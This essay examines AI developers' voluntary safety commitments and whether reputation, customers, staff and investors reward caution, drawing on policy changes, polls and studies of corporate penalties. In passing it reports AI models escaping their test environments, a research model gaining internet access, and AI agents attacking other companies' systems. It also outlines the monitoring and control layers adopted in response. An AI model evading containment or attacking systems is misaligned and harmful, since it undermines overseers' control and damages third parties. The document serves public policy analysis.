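Anthropic should have the strongest reputational reason of any company to keep its word. Former OpenAI employees founded it, largely because of disagreements about safety, and it has presented itself as the careful developer ever since.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and described the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised that if its safeguards fell behind, it would pause training until they caught up, regardless of what other companies were doing.

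Anthropic's safety commitments had some effect. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. These protections cost money and annoyed some legitimate users, but they didn't stop Anthropic from selling the model.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves much of the old promise into the second category. Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also added promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks, set public safety goals and do at least as much on safety as its competitors.

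Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller explanation on the online forum LessWrong. He works at Anthropic, had argued for the change inside the company and is married to its president, so he is not a disinterested source.

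Karnofsky thought that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others carried on. He also thought that some of the safeguards in the old policy, such as security strong enough to keep out a determined government, were probably beyond any company acting alone. Finally, he argued that a rigid promise can distort judgement, because staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model is safe if admitting it is dangerous would force the company to stop.

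That argument is worth taking seriously because evidence about dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous and the people interpreting it work for the company. But it applies to every promise that requires a sacrifice to keep. A bank's staff also have a reason to underestimate risks that would force it to hold more capital, and the usual remedy is to have someone outside the bank measure those risks.

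Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping pace with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

In terms of the condition for profitable caution, Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable and abandoned it when keeping it might have meant pausing development. To its credit, Anthropic changed the text openly and gave reasons. A company that did not care about its reputation could have left the old wording in place and interpreted it loosely. Anthropic's reputation for honesty may therefore have survived better than the promise did, which helps outsiders who need to know what a company is doing.

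### OpenAI's exception for its rivals

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In April 2025 it added an exception, saying it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, then publicly announce that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects hardly anybody if it is already freely available. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune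 that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

OpenAI's reasoning is sound for a single capability that is already publicly available, such as a recipe anyone can download. It is weaker when a second release reaches more users, costs less or works better. If several developers adopt the same exception, one release by the least careful of them can loosen the rules for all of them.

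Google DeepMind had adopted a similar position two months before OpenAI. Its February 2025 framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. The two companies thus held nearly the same view of what they owed the public if a rival acted irresponsibly, even though Google was 26 years old with a huge, trusted business and OpenAI was a newcomer without one.

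### Google and weapons

Google abandoned a simpler promise in the same month. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

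On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. The new principles call instead for human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep Google's work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

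Human Rights Watch replied that it was worrying for an industry leader to drop limits it had set for itself, and that the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace law. The old text was unusually easy to check, since a company either builds weapons or doesn't. Almost any military contract could satisfy the new text if enough people reviewed the contract.

Google's long record didn't prevent it from abandoning its old promise, which was prompted by a public embarrassment and lasted less than seven years. By 2025 its rivals were selling AI to the military, so Google would have lost more by refusing to do so, and breaking the promise would have looked less unusual. There is a reasonable case for a democracy's best engineers working on its defence, and someone who accepts it might think the new principles are better than the old.

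### OpenAI stops training

The most expensive publicly known act of restraint in 2026 came from a newcomer, OpenAI. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Axios reported at the time that the company would rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

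The old rules did not clearly call for this. The Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. The September pause was a response to a failure to contain a model, whatever its capability level.

OpenAI described the new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

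Critics had good reason to ask why this took so long. On 29 September, during the second pause, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

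OpenAI's pauses came after the damage, as did most of Microsoft's restraint. The pauses were also short. Stopping for eleven days is expensive for a company that has rented an enormous amount of computing power, but it is unlikely to lose the company a market. It is hard to say how much reputation contributed, because an AI system that gets onto the internet unexpectedly also alarms its developer, and OpenAI had regulators and a lawsuit to consider. Still, OpenAI did stop. Neither Microsoft's stricter promise to halt work until it can prove a system safe nor its draft code of conduct has yet faced a comparable test.

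### The White House accord

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a new commitment at the White House while the company's second pause was in force. Duball calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Three are established (Google, Meta and Nvidia) and three are newcomers (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX). They agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

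1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

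The second, third and fourth layers address the lack of checking in the 2023 promises. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find, or specify a result that would oblige a company to delay or withhold a model. Delaying or withholding a model is the costliest part of a safety commitment, and on this the accord requires less than most of the companies' own policies do.

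President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By early January outsiders will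 be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, which is more than they could check in 2023.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch where the others agreed to it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text and circulated it beforehand, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all recently disclosed that models had got beyond their test environments. A joint promise helps companies in that position because it repairs trust in the whole industry without singling out those with incidents to explain. Microsoft may have seen less to gain, but we can't tell from its missing signature alone whether it found the accord too strict, too weak or simply not its own.

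### The Dumfries House Principles

Microsoft and Amazon did contribute to that autumn's other pledge, a set of ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published on 4 December. The principles grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III had invited AI leaders.

It is unclear which companies, if any, signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text has no list of signatories, and The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants from those companies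 and Amazon who helped to develop the principles. The foundation's account is the safer one to follow. Employees' help in drafting the principles doesn't bind their employers, even morally.

The principles are broad. They call for prudence with the most advanced systems, human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes more specific guidance beneath them. For instance, if AI plays a part in a major decision about someone's health, education, security or treatment in court, that person should be able to appeal to a human. The principles set no deadlines, and no one will check whether companies follow them. They are hardly a safety commitment, because they state no conditions under which a company would have to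 act.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyber-attacks showed companies could not keep acting as if they alone decided what happened.

Microsoft seems to agree with part of that. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), also from December, asks governments to pass laws requiring them to test the most advanced models before release. That would be stricter than either pledge. It would also apply to Microsoft's rivals, several of which are ahead of it in building such models, so the company can call for the rule without having to adopt it before they do.

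## Do customers, staff and investors reward careful AI companies?

A company that keeps a costly safety commitment gains from it only if people notice and prefer the company for it. In early 2026 Anthropic kept two limits on its AI model, Claude, and lost a large customer as a result. The reactions of the public, buyers, staff and investors give some idea of what a company gains from being cautious.

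### How the Pentagon punished a restriction

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a deal with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree.

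Anthropic refused the day before, saying the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal wording that would let officials disregard the limits "at will" (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards as dispute nears*, 2026). A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, argued that the company already had the protection it wanted, since the government itself said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. But Amodei had pointed out that agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not have ruled out this kind of surveillance.

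President Trump and Hegseth then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products (The Washington Times, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and it tightened the wording after criticism.

In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage American systems. The lost contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026), but if interpreted broadly, the label could force every company that does business with the Pentagon to drop Claude.

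Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed with each other, partly because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

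The Pentagon objected to having a supplier that might refuse its requests, not to Claude's performance. A customer that wants an unrestricted product sees a supplier known for restraint as unreliable.

Anthropic could afford to lose 1% of its revenue, but Microsoft sells far more to the American government, so the same refusal would put more of its business at risk. A long record and a large trusted business can therefore make a company less willing to enforce a limit that an important customer dislikes, which reverses part of the "more to lose" argument.

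### What the public thinks of named companies

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth after pollsters described the dispute. The survey covered 1,541 voters and ran online from 8 to 12 March. The question presented Anthropic's limits as a way to prevent misuse, which probably helped the company. Responses differed sharply by party, with 78% of Democrats siding with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans with Hegseth.

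But when the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February for ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives Morning Consult's trust figures for named brands in March and April 2026, just after the dispute peaked. Morning Consult asked American adults how much they trusted each brand "to do the right thing", and surveyed between 700 and 5,000 people per brand each month. The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

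| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | No opinion | Share of those with an opinion who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic even after it defied the president. Gemini and Copilot did better, which fits the idea that an old, trusted name helps a new AI product, but Meta, also an old name, did worst. Over the year to April, net trust (the share who trust a brand minus the share who don't) rose by 6 points for Gemini and 1.4 points for Anthropic, and fell by 2.2 points for OpenAI. The dispute helped Anthropic little, if at all, with the general public.

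People who know Anthropic seem to think well of it. Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll surveyed 18,523 Americans between 13 February and 3 March for their 2026 reputation ranking. Respondents rated only companies they were familiar with, and Anthropic came 15th of 100, while OpenAI came 68th. Most of the survey period fell before the Pentagon's deadline, so the deadline probably wasn't the main reason for Anthropic's rank.

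A poll of young adults in August produced nearly the opposite result. CNBC and Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately That It's Almost Hard to Believe* (Wilkins, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35%. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman got 31%, although OpenAI's agents had recently attacked other companies' systems, while Google's Sundar Pichai got 26% and Amodei 24%.

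The published shares for trust and distrust add up to 100%, so the poll seems to have offered no "don't know" option. People who had never heard of Amodei would then have had to guess, and many probably chose distrust. His score is weak evidence that young people think Anthropic is careless, but it suggests that his warnings have not made him widely trusted.

### Distrust of the whole industry

Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, writes that only about 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used. He gives no source, but the figure comes from a survey commissioned by Anthropic, an AI company. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). AI companies scored lower than any other institution in the survey, including the federal government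 (20%) and independent experts (43%).

The survey's sample is very large and the result is unflattering to its sponsor, so there is little reason to doubt the number. It is easy to misread, though, because the question was about who should make decisions on AI. Someone may trust Microsoft with their email but think that no company should make those decisions. The survey also predates the Pentagon dispute and the summer's attacks by AI agents.

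Polls also show little public trust in companies' conduct. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots, but 40% think AI will* (2026). In May, Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about AI companies, and only 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the potential harm from their products. Laughlin reports more trust in other countries, with net trust in ChatGPT averaging 50 points across eight Asian countries, compared with 18 in the United States.

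Low trust in the industry weakens the reward for any one careful company. Because companies share a reputation, a careful one can lose customers after a rival's failure. People who distrust the industry are also less likely to believe what a company says about itself.

Suppose customers think that one developer in ten is careful. All the careful developers promise to be cautious, and so do 80% of the careless ones, because promises are easy to make. A customer who hears such a promise should raise her estimate that the developer is careful only from 10% to 12%. If the developer instead does something that every careful developer would do but only a tenth of careless ones would, such as giving up a large contract, her estimate should rise from 10% to 53%.

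A careful company in a distrusted industry can therefore still stand out, but only if it does something expensive and customers hear about it. Trent doubts that most people will ever learn to tell AI providers apart. The brand figures suggest that people already do to some extent, since trust in xAI fell 5.5 points in the same year that trust in Gemini rose 6 points.

### What consumers pay for and use

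In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, 44% of consumers said safety guardrails would increase their trust in AI, more than chose any other option. Endorsement by trusted brands came last, at 13%, which is a poor sign for companies that hope an established name will reassure people about a new technology. But people can tell a pollster they want guardrails without giving anything up, so they may not choose products accordingly.

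Choice experiments get closer to real behaviour because they make people trade one feature against another. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022), more than 1,000 Germans chose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features. They would pay extra for an assistant that explained itself, but not for one that used less energy. Explanations help the buyer, while most of the benefit of saving energy goes to other people.

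In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues had people make real purchases using a shopping search engine. When it displayed clear privacy ratings, people paid about 60 cents more on a $15 item, a premium of about 4%, to buy from a site that protected their data better. The premium depended on shoppers being able to see the rating. Neither experiment covered protection against AI that endangers strangers, but the German result suggests that consumers would pay little for it.

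The Pentagon dispute was a natural test of whether people would switch, and for a few days they did. On 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app had jumped by 295% in a day, TechCrunch reported. But removing an app takes seconds and doesn't cancel a subscription.

By the summer it was hard to find much effect among ordinary users. In August YouGov (2026) reported that 33.7% of American adults who had recently used generative AI liked ChatGPT best and 6.1% preferred Claude. eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had lost 5.9 points since February, while Gemini had gained 6.8 and Copilot 3. Anger over military AI seems an unlikely reason for users to leave ChatGPT for Gemini, since Google had dropped its own promise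 not to build weapons a year earlier.

Richer users may be an exception. Morning Consult's mid-2026 newsletter, *Our Best Intel*, reports that Claude's share among Americans earning at least $100,000 rose by 9 points to 17%. That rise is more than a weekend's protest, but people with well-paid office jobs are also likely to use AI for work, and they may simply have found Claude good at it.

Distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, although trust in the leading brands had been falling since October 2025.

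### What business buyers want

Businesses have more reason than consumers to ask how a supplier controls its models, because they may be held responsible for the results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* reports that leaders from Wall Street, government and technology at the council's 2026 meetings wanted assurance that AI was reliable, secure, confidential and safe, so that they could satisfy boards, regulators and clients.

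Their purchases are less consistent with this. The same article notes that businesses continue to explore open-weight models, most of them Chinese, for high-stakes decisions. Anyone can download and modify these models, so their developers have little control over how people use them. Executives who say they want "controllability" may mostly mean control for themselves, which a supplier's red lines don't provide.

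One of the most quoted surveys of business spending on language models ranks Anthropic first, but it comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 is firmer evidence. According to Fortune's report on the filing, third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue had grown by about 144% in the second quarter, just after the Pentagon imposed its label. Most customers evidently did not take the government's side, or did not care. Anthropic also announced that Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology firm, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and to build products with it for banks, hospitals and public bodies.

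The figures show that a developer can refuse a powerful customer and still prosper, at least if it has a product that other customers badly want. That doesn't mean buyers paid for caution. Anthropic was already growing very fast before the dispute, and many customers chose Claude because it writes good software.

### Where staff choose to work

Staff may value caution more than customers do. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported in its *State of Talent Report* that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. However, the rapid rise in the value of Anthropic's shares also gave people a reason to join and stay, and Google DeepMind had almost the same retention rate without Anthropic's reputation for caution.

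Some AI employees have publicly explained why they left. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. In the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the company's military agreement, but OpenAI kept the agreement.

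Employees can also oppose restraint. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose job was to restrain the company, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many employees had been expecting to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Some were surely also loyal to him.

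Employee protests seem to have become less effective since 2018, when thousands of Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and kept the contract. Staff have influence when a company would struggle to replace them, and that applies more to a few hundred AI researchers than to most employees.

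A careful reputation also attracts people who will hold the company to it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning from Anthropic, which is more cautious than some of its rivals. Hiring safety experts can also weaken outside scrutiny. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, AI companies have used better pay and shares to lure staff away from the organisations that evaluate them.

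### What investors have tolerated

Fortune's March article found Anthropic's investors divided over the refusal. One fund manager expected little harm because it was "really just one contract", while others were pleased by the goodwill it had earned the company. Anthropic had raised money in February at a valuation of $380 billion. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that by September it was expected to seek a valuation of about $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public. Investors tolerated the refusal, but revenue was growing so fast that they had little reason to object.

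Investors seem to react differently to a slowdown across the industry. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause, and share prices around the world dipped the following Monday, Olson reports. One day's prices are weak evidence, but we would expect this response, because a pause would delay the growth shareholders are paying for, whereas giving up a small contract costs them very little.

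Listed companies tell investors that reputation matters to them. Microsoft says in its annual reports that its reputation affects its ability to attract and keep consumer, business and public-sector customers. In 2018 it added a warning that AI products could harm its brand if they were controversial because of their effects on human rights, privacy or jobs. Alphabet warned a few months later that ethical problems with AI could reduce demand for its products. By 2025, 38% of S&P 500 companies were warning of reputational risk from AI, making it the most frequently mentioned AI risk, according to The Conference Board, a business research group.

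These warnings support Suleyman's premise that Microsoft has a reputation to lose, but they include no estimate of the loss. Lawyers write the warnings largely to protect the company if shareholders later sue, so they list almost anything that might go wrong. Companies can also describe their own restraint as a risk. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has told investors that its decision not to work with the Chinese Communist Party may limit its growth.

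### Does talk of safety frighten customers?

Some critics think a company loses more than it gains by talking about safety. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, compares Amodei with the airlines, which had learned by the 1930s to keep safety out of their advertising. They avoided even pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work, in case these made people think of a crash. Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s by assuring passengers that it was secure. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. On this view, when Amodei associates Anthropic with safety, he implies that AI in general is unsafe, and people come to distrust all of it.

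Amodei replied in an August 2026 post that warnings weren't the cause, and blamed the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases. He also called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with roots in decades of scepticism towards large institutions, as quoted in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

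The polls give him some support. If warnings of catastrophe had caused the distrust, catastrophe would probably be among people's top worries. In Anthropic's survey the most common fear was job losses, at 64%, and people worried more about criminals misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". In Morning Consult's May survey only 20% saw a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilisation. But executives, including Amodei, have also predicted job losses, and Axios (2026) says those predictions are adding to Americans' apprehension. His warnings may therefore have made people afraid for their jobs.

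The airline comparison also leaves out regulation. Airlines can say little about safety because governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes. AI buyers have no comparable assurance and have to rely more on what the developer says. Pan Am's mistake was advertising protection that it did not provide, not just mentioning security. In 1992 a jury found that its security failures before the bombing amounted to wilful misconduct.

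Others object that the safety talk is marketing. Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new regulation, but that it "would be good for his business over the long-term". David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, calls such proposals regulatory capture, meaning that established firms use rules to keep out competitors.

The claim that reputation restrains companies depends on caution being profitable, so a profit motive doesn't undermine it. But refusing the Pentagon brought Anthropic wide publicity for a week, while a company that spends the same amount of money testing a little-known model gets no such attention.

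## Which costs companies more, lost reputation or legal liability?

Economists have measured both penalties in detail for one kind of misconduct, false accounting, and found that the legal penalty was much smaller than the reputational one. We might expect the reverse for a little-known AI model. If a company skips a safety test on such a model, its customers will probably never find out, so its reputation won't suffer, but a court might still make the company pay if the model later hurts someone.

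*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed 585 companies that American authorities charged with misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Fines and shareholder settlements averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational penalty was about 7.5 times as large.

### Splitting the loss

When a company admits to false accounts, the bad news usually comes in stages: the company announces the problem, regulators investigate and bring charges, and shareholders sue. Karpoff and colleagues added up each company's abnormal returns on the days of these announcements. For the 384 companies with enough data to calculate the loss and divide it into parts, the loss averaged 38% of the company's value and totaled $152.5 billion.

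Part of that fall only corrected an inflated price. In the paper's example, a company has assets of $100 on its books, and investors value it at 1.5 times that figure, or $150. Its managers then overstate the assets by $10, which raises its market value to $165. When investors learn the truth, the value should fall by $15 even if nobody sues and every customer stays.

To estimate this correction for real companies, the researchers took each company's largest single-year asset write-off during the case and multiplied it by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. They then subtracted the fines and settlements the company later paid, assuming that investors had predicted these correctly on average. They treated the remainder as lost reputation.

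| Cause of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share of the loss | Loss per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the false accounts | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Fines and shareholder settlements | $13.6 billion | 8.9% | $0.36 |
| Remainder, counted as reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |

At these rates, the company in the example would lose about $61 for inflating its value by $15. Roughly $5 of that would come from legal penalties and $41 from lost reputation.

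The average legal penalty is also misleading, because a few very large cases raise it. WorldCom, Cendant and AOL Time Warner account for more than half of the money paid in fines and settlements in the study, while most of the 585 companies paid neither.

### The trouble with a remainder

The researchers estimated the $101.5 billion loss from distrust by subtraction, not direct observation, so the figure includes every other cost they missed or underestimated. They also deliberately included the time managers spent on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls, which are real costs but not profits lost because people trust the company less.

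A more serious problem is that managers often falsify accounts because business is going badly. When the truth comes out, investors learn that last year's profits were false and that the growth they expected isn't coming. A correction based on one year's write-off may miss much of the fall in market value caused by the lower growth, which would then look like lost reputation even if no customer or lender cared about the fraud.

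The method is least reliable for single companies. For 78 of the 384, the remainder was zero or negative, which taken literally means that the scandal did not harm their reputation or even improved it. Such errors may cancel out in an average, but the same subtraction would be an unreliable way to estimate what one AI company lost in one scandal.

Karpoff and colleagues tested how large an error would change their conclusion. If the correction for false accounts were 50% larger, the remaining loss would still be more than five times the legal penalties. If companies had also spent as much on their legal defence as they paid in fines and settlements, the remaining loss would be more than 6.5 times the penalties. Among companies that survived the whole process, it was an even larger share of the total loss, 73%, so it doesn't just reflect the collapse of failing businesses. The true ratio of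 remaining loss to penalties could easily be four or ten, but the legal penalties were very probably the smaller cost.

The remainder tended to be a larger share of the loss at companies that did research and development or had a lot of intangible assets, such as patents and brands. The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, but the pattern makes sense. Customers of such companies rely on promises that are hard to write into a contract, such as an AI developer's promise to test its models carefully.

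### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

False financial accounts deceive investors and lenders, who deal with the company directly and can demand better terms or refuse to deal with it again. To find out whether companies lose as much when they harm people who don't do business with them, we need a study that covers both kinds of victim.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines this question in Britain. From 2001 to early 2011, British financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. British shareholders rarely sue over such cases, so investors had little further legal cost to estimate. From 341 announcements, the study kept the 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked, gave the full penalty and did not coincide with other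 important news.

In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors. Abbey Life, part of Lloyds, for example, had sold people unsuitable mortgage policies and paid a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation. Companies in this group lost 2.62% of their value over three days. Fines and compensation explain 0.31 percentage points of that, which leaves a reputational penalty of 2.31 points, about 7.5 times the legal cost. The match with the American ratio is partly luck, but it is reassuring that a cleaner method gave a similar answer. The paper's headline ratio of nearly nine covers all 40 cases but leaves out compensation. Including compensation lowers it to about five.

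The other 14 cases harmed third parties. Abbey National, for instance, paid a £2.32 million fine for weak checks against money laundering. These firms' shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, although their fines were slightly larger relative to firm value than those in the other group.

Customers have little reason to leave a company over harm to people who aren't its customers. A bank's failure to stop money laundering doesn't make its mortgages worse, but a new borrower should worry if the bank has cheated earlier ones.

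Studies of pollution, where the victims are more obvious, give a similar result. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties and tended to move with them. Little or none of the loss is therefore left to attribute to reputation. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, gives the sample as 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with known fines for 148 of them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases.

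### How far to trust the pattern

The British evidence on third parties comes from only 14 cases, so the margin of error is wide enough to hide a loss of about 2%. The cases were also rather technical, with half involving failures to report transactions properly, and investors may have dismissed them as trivial. When Armour and colleagues added back cases they had excluded, for a total of 80, the average loss for harming customers or investors shrank to 1.32%. They also mention a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than most earlier research.

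The pollution studies are larger, and some of the violations must have hurt people badly. But these studies too measure averages, and a typical violation does far less harm than a disaster. In one extreme case, BP's shares lost about half their value, or roughly $100 billion, in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in April 2010. The company eventually paid more than $60 billion in clean-up costs, fines and compensation, which could explain well over half of the fall. Harm to strangers can therefore be ruinous for a company, mainly when the law makes it pay.

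Alexander and Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter?* that a crime against strangers should damage a company's reputation when customers, lenders and suppliers learn something from it about their own future dealings with the company. The crime can alarm them if it reveals dishonest managers or poor internal controls. On this view, a formal conviction adds to the reputational penalty only if people learn something new from it.

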